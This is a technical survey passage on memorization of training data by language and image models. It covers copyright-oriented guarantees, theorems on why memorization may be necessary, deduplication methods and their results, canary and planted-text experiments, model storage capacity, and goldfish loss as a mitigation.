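Cohen found that even a small k permits copying over many requests. For example, a model could respond to the number j with the jth binary digit of its training data. A safe model with no information about the data would output a random digit and be right half the time. Each response is at most twice as likely as under the safe model, so the first model satisfies the definition with k = 1. But a user who enters every number in turn gets the whole dataset. With a smaller k, the model can return the correct digit only slightly more often than chance, so the user has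 to request each digit repeatedly to recover the data.

Nobody would build such a model, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But a small k isn't enough to rule out verbatim copying, a gap that differential privacy doesn't have.

### The objection that copyright is not privacy

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to using either guarantee as a legal standard because they think both are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Copyright law lets later authors use facts, ideas, works whose protection has expired, and sometimes even protected wording. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, which the Supreme Court treated as fair use. A model that had never encountered the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a near access-free model could hardly write it either. The guarantee can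 also be too lenient, since the Warhol portraits can carry protected expression into a model that satisfies it.

Cohen agrees with all of this but thinks it only counters the claim that a guarantee matches copyright law exactly, which nobody should make. He argues that a guarantee is useful as long as satisfying it is enough to prevent infringement. Such a guarantee may be so strict that the developer loses some lawful outputs, but it can't be so lenient that it permits infringement.

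This seems right, and it makes the Warhol example much more damaging than the parody. Cohen also concedes other critics' point that a developer can't escape liability by showing that a model without access to the work might have produced the same text, because the real model did have access. Such a guarantee is valuable because it makes copies rare.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's replacement takes its name from an engineering practice. A company that wants to build a product compatible with a competitor's can give its engineers a description of what the competitor's product does without letting them see it, so that any similarity is a coincidence.

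He applies the idea to the user of a model. In the imaginary clean room, the developer has removed one copyrighted work and everything derived from it from the training data. A user is β-blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work in the clean room is at most β, whichever work is missing. The same limit applies to works that were never in the data. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

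This covers everything the user does with the model, including long series of prompts and prompts that describe a work's ideas. A user who types in a novel and asks for it back isn't blameless, because the same request would also produce a copy in the clean room.

Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. If the data give access to N copyrighted works, the guarantee holds with:

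κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Take ε = 5 and N = 200,000, and suppose δ is small enough to ignore. The user's risk is then up to 30 million times β. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could keep β to one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the bound on copying is about 3%, and at one in a million it is far above 1. He suggests that a novelist like Stephen King would want κ to be one in a billion, which would require a β of about 3 in 10¹⁷. (Cohen gives 10⁻¹⁵, but his formula yields the smaller number.)

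The factor N arises because the proof adds up the risk from every work separately. Cohen calls this unreasonably pessimistic, since someone who wants a realistic picture of a bird is in no danger of copying the Cat in the Hat. A better proof might greatly reduce this factor.

The data requirement is harder to relax. Cohen considers it hopeless to assemble a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch, though he thinks tens of thousands of items would be feasible for fine-tuning. No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen writes "I don't have a good answer" to the question of why people should be able to avoid copying works they know well. More practically, he suggests that the provider should pay for infringement whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could establish in court.

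### Why accurate models may have to memorize

Other theorems concern what a developer gives up by preventing memorization. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies models that assign labels, such as "bus" or "bird", to examples. He counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

His argument depends on three assumptions. The data come from many small groups, such as buses photographed from unusual angles. The model can't reliably label a group until it has seen a member of it. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each group is, and the frequencies have a long tail, meaning that many rare groups together make up a substantial share of the data.

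Suppose only one of n training examples shows a bus from below. Memorizing its label will help with future pictures if about one in n of all pictures shows this view, but not if the view is so rare that it never appears again. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true. Since views that make up about one in n pictures are collectively important, the best strategy is to memorize all the one-off examples, including those that turn out to be useless.

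Feldman's theorem gives the cost of doing otherwise:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples that the model mislabels)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

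Some evidence suggests that real data behave like this. Feldman describes later experiments in which he and Chiyuan Zhang removed examples with memorized labels from standard image collections, and models trained on the remaining data were significantly less accurate. VaultGemma's poor score on trivia is also consistent with the theorem.

But memorizing a picture's label does not require memorizing the picture. A model could learn to label a strange shape as a bus without being able to draw it.

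### When a model must store whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels to entire examples. One of its tasks is a simplified form of next-word prediction. Each group has its own secret string of d random binary digits. A training example names a group and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly with some errors. Given another such beginning, the model must predict the next digit.

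If the training data contains just one example from a group, the test question could be about any position in it. The digits are random, so the model can't store them more compactly. It has to keep practically the whole example, including the errors, because a single example doesn't show which digits are wrong.

For a single example without errors, they prove that the model must retain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε′)) bits

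where ε′ is how far the model's error rate exceeds the best possible, and h(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z). The average example is about d/2 digits long. A model with the lowest possible error must therefore keep all of it. At one percentage point above the lowest error it must keep at least 86%, and at five points at least 53%.

The result holds for any training method, but more data can reduce the need to memorize. With a million equally common groups and a million examples, about 368,000 examples are the only ones from their groups. With ten million examples, that number falls to about 450. It probably falls more slowly in real text, because a larger collection also includes new obscure subjects.

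The proof also assumes that the groups are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help with another. This is untrue of language, where a model trained on a thousand contracts can predict much of the next one. Brown, Bun and colleagues expect a weaker version of their result to hold without this assumption, but they don't prove it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds that memorization is also necessary in some other tasks with many features and only one relevant example. According to a survey from the same year, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

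It is easy to overstate what the theorems imply for large language models. At 16 bits per parameter and about 3 bits of information per token, VaultGemma's weights could hold less than 0.05% of its training data. A model that small relative to its data can't store most of the examples that appear only once, so the theorems imply that it loses some accuracy, not that it memorizes them. The theorems also concern text that appears once, whereas repetition seems to be a major cause of the copying that has led to lawsuits.

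A need to memorize also doesn't imply a need to regurgitate. The theorems concern information in the weights, and Brown, Bun and colleagues leave open how much of it an outsider could recover in general, though they recovered over 97% of the digits in one-off examples from simple models trained on artificial data. In principle, a model could memorize everything it needs to be accurate while a guarantee like near access-freeness limited what it output.

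### Why image generators don't simply return their training pictures

For diffusion models, a perfect fit to the training data would ruin the product. During training, the model receives a picture with added noise and predicts the original. If x is the noisy picture, σ is the strength of the noise and x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blend of them:

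best prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), so pictures closer to x count for more. When the noise is strong, x could have come from almost any of the pictures, so the best prediction is a blur. The closest picture gets nearly all the weight when the noise is weak.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, and their squared distances from x differ by 10. The closer one gets 51% of the weight at σ = 10, 99.3% at σ = 1, and all but about two billionths at σ = 0.5. A generator removes noise gradually, so a model that had learned these predictions perfectly would end at a training picture every time.

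Real generators mostly make new pictures, so something keeps them from fitting their training data perfectly. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes this to "implicit dynamical regularization" in training. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it is implicit because nobody adds it on purpose, and dynamical because it comes from how training unfolds over time. For this explanation to work, a model must become a good generator well before it reaches a perfect fit, so that developers can stop training in between.

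This would account for a model's overall behavior, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular picture. A photograph that appears a hundred times in the data counts a hundred times as much in the training objective, so the model may well fit it closely while the rest of its output is still new. Longer training on the same pictures could also bring the model closer to the perfect fit. Finding out how often this happens in practice takes experiments.

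## Training experiments that remove duplicates

Web text is very repetitive. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appears 61,036 times in C4, a collection of web pages often used to train language models. These copies remained even though C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

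If repetition causes memorization, removing duplicates should make a model copy less of its training data. Researchers have tested this by training similar models on the same data with and without duplicates.

### Finding repeated text

Lee and colleagues used one method to find exact repeats and another to find near-duplicates, both faster than comparing every page with every other page. That comparison would take far too long, because C4's pages, about 360 million of them, form 65 quadrillion pairs.

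For exact repeats, they built a suffix array. Here a suffix means all the text from a given point to the end, not the continuation in an extraction test. The method has five steps:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. Take the suffix that starts at each position.
3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically and record where each one starts. This list of positions is the suffix array.
4. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. If both begin with the same 50 or more tokens, that passage occurs at both positions.
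5. Delete the passage from one of the two documents.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. Sorting puts repeats next to each other, so a program can find them all in one pass through the list.

A suffix array misses pages that differ by a word or two in every line. C4 contains holiday advertisements, for example, that are identical except for the cities and dates. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap:

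1. Break each document into overlapping runs of five tokens.
2. Use a hash function to turn each run into a random-looking number, and keep only the document's smallest number.
3. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into b bands of r numbers each.
5. Treat two documents as a possible match if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

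The overlap s, called the Jaccard index, is the number of different runs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. Every one of these runs is equally likely to get the smallest number, so the two documents' smallest numbers agree with probability s. All the numbers in a band agree with probability sʳ, and the chance that at least one band matches is:

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

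Take r = 5 and b = 20. If two documents overlap by 80%, each band matches with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that all 20 bands fail is about 0.67²⁰, or 0.04%, so the method almost always catches the pair. At 50% overlap, it catches the pair 47% of the time. Lee and colleagues used a much longer signature, with 450 bands of 20 numbers, which separates the two cases more sharply:

| Overlap | Chance of a match, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
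|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 97% | 30% |
| 80% | 99.96% | 99.5% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

They then checked each possible match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other. They found that 3% of the pages in C4 and 14% of the news articles in the RealNews dataset were near-duplicates. Exact repeats of at least 50 tokens made up 7% of the text in C4 and 19% in RealNews.

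### How much less models copy

Lee and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One used the original C4, one used C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one used C4 without exact repeats. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

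| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14. The comparison included only one large model of each kind, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from chance variation in training.

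Unlike differential privacy, deduplication had no obvious drawback. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and the one trained without exact repeats did better on Wikipedia. They did worse only on test pages that had duplicates in the original training data, which the original model had in effect already seen. Training also took less computation because there was less text. By 2022, most developers of large language models who described their data in any detail said they had removed duplicates, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open model of that name.

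Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, retested two of these models by generating a million texts with each. They counted the different 400-character passages from the training data that each model produced. The model trained without exact repeats produced about 20 times fewer.

For several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they also counted how often each 100-character passage occurred in the training data and how often the model generated it. A passage that occurred 10 times in the data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model that repeated its training data at random would generate it only 10 times as often. This helps explain why deduplication works so well, since removing nine of a passage's ten copies could reduce copying of it by much more than 90%.

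However, the curve may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because the number of copies of each passage was not assigned at random. Text that appears on hundreds of pages tends to be licenses, menus and advertising, which may be easier to predict even without repetition. The retraining experiment is better evidence of cause, because the models differed only in whether their training data contained the duplicates.

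The improvement is also smaller when the prompt comes from the training data. Lee and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of pages that had duplicates in C4. The original model continued more than 40% of them almost exactly as in the source. The other two did so much less often, but they still copied more from these pages than from pages that never had duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that deduplication missed some copies, because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text can't find them all.

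### Duplicate images

Two copies of a picture rarely match pixel for pixel, since websites resize, crop and compress them. Developers can instead compare learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and the network's training gives similar pictures similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, a common measure is:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

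The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, and it falls as they differ more. The developer picks a threshold and removes one picture from each pair that scores above it.

OpenAI used a neural network to find duplicate pictures in the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 (*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, 2022). To avoid comparing every pair, it grouped the pictures into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With K clusters of equal size, this takes about 1/K as many comparisons, but it misses duplicates that land in different clusters. OpenAI therefore grouped the pictures into clusters in five different ways and combined the results. On a subset of the data, this found 97% of the duplicate pairs.

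OpenAI noticed that earlier versions of its image model sometimes reproduced training pictures. To study this, the company generated a picture for each of 50,000 captions from the training data and sorted the results by how closely they resembled the original pictures. Staff who inspected the closest matches found a few hundred copies, and OpenAI traced the problem to pictures that appeared many times in the data. After retraining the model on deduplicated data, OpenAI repeated the test and found no copies. If even 0.006% of such prompts had produced a copy, the test would probably have caught at least one.

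*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a much smaller effect for CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Removing 5,275 pictures that closely resembled others and retraining the model reduced the number of training pictures it reproduced by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. According to the paper, deduplication should work better for large collections, where it found a much stronger link between repetition and copying. Training on a small collection also repeats each picture many times, even if the picture has no duplicates.

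Some pictures seem to be especially easy to memorize. The same paper compared the 1,280 pictures with 361 that a very different kind of image generator had memorized from half of the dataset. The two lists shared 244 pictures, while chance would predict about 10. Duplicates could explain part of this overlap. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) offers another possible explanation, linking memorization of a picture to how few similar pictures are in the training data. Models trained on more pictures memorized less, and their memorization depended less on how isolated a picture was. If that link also holds for large image generators, an unusual photograph could be at risk even if it occurs only once.

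Captions also affect copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which text-to-image models often copied training pictures, while models trained without captions often didn't. A distinctive caption may lead the model back to one picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had deduplicated its training pictures, no longer copied from groups of near-identical pictures but still copied where captions were similar. A search for duplicate pictures wouldn't find repeated captions, so a developer would need to check for those separately.

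### Copies that deduplication misses

Many developers deduplicate only whole documents. This removes a second copy of a news article but not a paragraph that fifty different articles quote. Both collections that Kandpal and colleagues studied had gone through some deduplication, yet each still contained millions of 400-character passages that occurred at least 10 times. RealNews's developers compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so a duplicate with a different byline could go undetected.

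Newer datasets have the same problem. SlimPajama is a collection of 627 billion tokens. Its creators removed almost half of the original data as near-duplicate documents, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that SlimPajama still contains more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times.

Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would catch most quotations but miss altered copies, which Shilov and colleagues call fuzzy duplicates. To measure how much these contribute to memorization, they wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered copies of each, and trained four existing models further on text containing them. They then tested how reliably they could tell these passages from similar ones they had left out of the training data. Finally, they calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result,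 as a ratio to the number of altered copies. A ratio of 0.6 means that ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones.

| Change to each 100-token copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| Random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones turned parts of a passage into nonsense but still left a value of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases, which kept the meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably scored higher than Llama's because they reused more of the original phrases. These results suggest that developers can focus deduplication on matching words, without having to find every retelling of a story. But the models had at most a few billion parameters,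 and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

Altered copies are hard to detect. A document of 100 tokens contains 96 runs of five consecutive tokens. If ten tokens change, far enough apart that each change alters five different runs, 46 runs stay the same. The two versions share 46 of 146 distinct runs, an overlap of 32%, even though 90% of their tokens are the same. MinHash with 20 bands of 5 hashes would detect this pair about 6% of the time, and the setting that Lee and colleagues used would almost never detect it. A search for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens would also miss the pair if no unchanged stretch were that long.

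Shilov and colleagues measured how common such copies are by searching 5% of SlimPajama for altered versions of 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in the dataset. They estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 more copies with at most 14 edits. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share a template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts. If a developer removed exact repeats of 50 tokens, about 6,000 altered copies with up to 30 edits would remain per sequence. The researchers estimated that each such copy has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact one. If these effects add up, the remaining copies would be equivalent to more than 1,800 exact ones, so most of the repetition would remain.

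That sum is only a rough guide, because the experiments used far fewer copies and the 100 sequences were chosen for being so repetitive. An ordinary blog paragraph wouldn't have thousands of altered versions. But altered copies also occur in less extreme cases. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile collection also had a version with at most four tokens changed. For 10% of repeated sequences, altered copies were as numerous as exact ones. Studies that count only exact copies, like that of Kandpal and colleagues, therefore understate how often a model has seen some passages.

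Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of every passage, and a model can memorize a passage from a single copy. Kandpal and colleagues found that this is rare. Among training passages that a model had reproduced, their best detection method identified about 10% of those that occurred only once in the data, when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of new text. The two rates should have been about the same if the model had memorized none of those passages. Even a small chance of memorization may be too high for a private medical record.

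### When developers want repetition

Some repeated text is worth keeping. Lee and colleagues point out that a model may need to know a famous quotation word for word, and that answering factual questions requires some memorization. If many pages credit the same source in the same words, deduplication might delete the credit from most of them and leave the quoted material, so the model would learn the material without learning who wrote it. Deleting passages from the middle of a document also makes the document less coherent.

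Developers also repeat some training data on purpose. OpenAI included its best sources more than once when it trained GPT-3, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B*, and Google did the same for VaultGemma. This might well improve a model's general knowledge, but the best sources are likely to include books and journalism, whose owners are the most likely to sue.

When text is scarce, a developer may train on the whole dataset many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on 100 million tokens from C4. The models predicted new text best after 59 passes, with or without additional deduplication. By then, even a sentence that appeared once in the data had been used 59 times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of copying, for both unique and repeated passages. Repeated passes therefore undo part of the benefit of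 deduplication, though commercial models train on far more text and need fewer passes.

### Removing a passage and retraining

An even more direct experiment is to remove the passages a model has memorized from its training data and train it again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch.

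The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with about six times as much text. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 210 billion tokens after removing 1,000 passages that the original had memorized. The new model completed 74.4% of the removed passages, although they report only "above 60%" in their appendix. Many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other standard text. One was an advertisement for a genealogy website that invited readers to "find more Karri relatives". Removing that exact passage would leave versions of the advertisement with other surnames, from which a model could easily learn the rest.

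Cooper and colleagues argue that these results do not show that a model can reproduce text it never trained on, or that verbatim output is poor evidence of memorization. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contain anything within a stated number of edits of it. By that definition, many of the deleted passages were still in the data, and the completions show that the model memorized the copies that remained. They add that a valid test needs comparison text with no near-duplicates in the training data.

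Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the deleted passages that the new model still completed, searched for near-duplicates in its training data, and found some for every passage. They blame the usual definition of training data, which is based on exact runs of tokens. Meta, for example, looked for runs of eight tokens when it checked whether test questions had leaked into the data for Llama 3. The few passages that a model still completed after the strictest deletion were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Other models trained on different data often completed them too.

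Cooper and colleagues therefore seem to be right that these experiments don't undermine extraction as evidence. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly trained on that passage or something very close to it. But the experiments make it harder to say which document the model learned the passage from. If a newspaper's article also appears on twenty other websites, a verbatim copy in the model's output doesn't show that the developer took the text from the newspaper's site.

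Deleting one version of a text may do little to stop a model from reproducing it. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on as many as 2,000 altered versions of a text that the models had never seen. None of the versions shared a long run of tokens with the original, and about half the tokens in each were random. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete one of the texts word for word. Ordinary web pages are less contrived, but excerpts, transcripts with errors and reformatted copies have a similar effect.

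When an author or a court asks a developer to remove a work, the developer can retrain the model from scratch without it. Researchers use this as the standard for judging faster ways of removing a work's influence from a model. But if the developer deletes only the exact text, the retrained model may still be able to reproduce the parts that other pages quote or adapt. The developer would also have to search for those pages, then test whether the new model still continues passages from the work when prompted with them.

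## Training experiments with planted text and altered training

Deleting a passage from the training data often leaves other versions of it behind. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of copies of a passage that the data do not otherwise contain, then testing how much of it the trained model has memorized. They can then change the training procedure and see whether the model memorizes less.

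### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard version of this test. They call the planted passage a canary, after the birds that once warned coal miners of gas. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill in the blank at random and add the sentence to the training data, once or many times.
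3. Train the model as usual.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to every possible version of the sentence, and rank the versions from most to least probable.

The result is a number called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible versions) − log₂(rank of the planted version)

In one test, the planted number was 281265017. The trained model assigned it the highest probability of the billion possible numbers, about 15 times that of the next most likely number, which differed in a single digit. Its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the highest possible. A number ranked 1,000th would have an exposure of about 20 bits, and a number absent from the training data would have an exposure below 1 bit about half the time.

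Ranking can detect memorization that simple prompting misses. After "The random number is", the same model's most probable next digit was 0, so a user who always took the most probable continuation would not have seen the planted number. A more thorough search recovered planted numbers, but only when their exposure was close to the maximum. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to detect slight memorization in fine-tuned models that don't output the planted code.

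Google applied the test to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. Canaries that appeared only once in about a billion sequences showed no measurable memorization. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which ranked it among the most probable 0.1% of candidates but far from first.

A model might memorize a random number planted in a news article only because the number is artificial and out of place. To check this, Carlini and colleagues also trained small models on real emails from Enron employees, and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

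### Books and biographies in larger models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted more natural text in the training data of larger models. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, with and without planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so if the models memorize the frequent items better, repetition must be the cause.

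The researchers first removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted items, so they knew which texts each model had seen and how often. Leftover copies could otherwise have distorted the results, as they probably did in the retraining experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk.

They then measured how often an attack ranked a planted passage above one they had left out, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For passages from little-known books, the best attack on the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens was right 55% of the time after one copy, 62% after 4, 81% after 16 and over 99% after 64. This shows that the model retained something about the passages, but not that it could recite them.

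Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly all tests, even though both corpora contained the same planted items. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for unplanted text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% of the memorized sequences occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples.

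Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. The experiment held the number of copies fixed, so this should work for a private record, which still appears once however large the corpus becomes. It is less promising for a hit song, because a collection of web pages five times as large would probably also contain many more copies of the lyrics.

Timing also made a large difference. When the researchers planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout. A developer could therefore train on sensitive text first, but would have to know which text is sensitive. Developers who save their best books and journalism for the end of training may make that text more likely to be memorized. The timing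 experiments used only the smaller model and 100 billion tokens.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, tested whether models could reproduce much longer passages. They trained three models on 83 billion tokens that included book excerpts of about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. Each level of repetition had 500 different excerpts. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table gives the longest continuation that each model reproduced without error, and the number of excerpts for which it did so.

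| Times planted | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

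The largest model reproduced almost half of the excerpts it was trained on 128 times, while the smallest reproduced hardly any. All three models reproduced an excerpt best when prompted with its opening, which had always stood at the start of a training sequence, and did much worse when the prompt began even a hundred tokens later. Xu and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text later in the training sequence, which made it harder to extract and did not hurt general performance.

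Models may still memorize planted text differently from a real book. The planted copies were identical, whereas training data also contains reviews, quotations and study guides of a famous novel. Wei and colleagues expected their models to memorize popular books better for this reason, but found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. The effect could be greater in commercial models. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models.

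### How much a model can store

A model can't memorize more than its weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a trained model gives a string the probability P, a compression program that uses the model needs only −log₂ P bits for it. The difference is what the model has memorized:

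memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ P)

As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorized rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

This number depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in one adapter, which is a small set of extra weights used to fine-tune an existing model. All are far below the 16 bits a parameter usually occupies.

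At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. Ordinary text contains about 3 bits of information per token, so such a model could store less than 0.1% of its training data word for word. If it used its whole capacity for novels of 100,000 tokens each, it could still hold about 96,000 of them, so the limit doesn't rule out memorization of any particular book.

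Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. With small datasets, the models could complete every training passage. With large enough datasets, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict. This is good evidence that models rarely memorize an average passage that appears once in a very large corpus. The results provide little evidence about unusual or repeated passages, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

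### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict every token of a passage. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed skipping some of them. The model still reads the whole passage, but the training program leaves one in every k tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that it tries to reduce:

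goldfish loss = −(1/m) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and m is the number of tokens that are not skipped. When the trained model reaches a skipped token, it has to predict it from general patterns of language. A wrong prediction usually leads the output away from the original text.

Skipping tokens during training protects long passages more than short ones. A model that gives each memorized token a probability of 99.9% will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those correctly 95% of the time, the figure falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%. A short secret may get no protection, because when one token in four is skipped at random, a three-token secret has a 42% chance of containing no skipped token.

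The program must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues do this with a hash function, which turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/k, the program skips the next token.

"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" tests the goldfish loss, which leaves about one in every k tokens out of the training loss. Its harshest test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly after ordinary training and none after training with the goldfish loss at k = 4. Another test trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times each. At k = 3 and k = 4, the models' output resembled those passages about as much as the output of a model that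 had never seen them.

The main drawback is extra computation. A model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion at k = 4. Hans and colleagues found little change on standard benchmarks. An outside comparison of their models, *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), confirms that skipping more tokens reduces copying but makes the model worse at predicting text.

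Skipping far fewer tokens may be enough for long passages. When Xu and colleagues skipped only 2% of tokens, the overlap between the model's output and the original book fell from above 0.95 to below 0.4, and benchmark scores did not drop. An overlap of 1 is a perfect copy, and unrelated passages score about 0.18.

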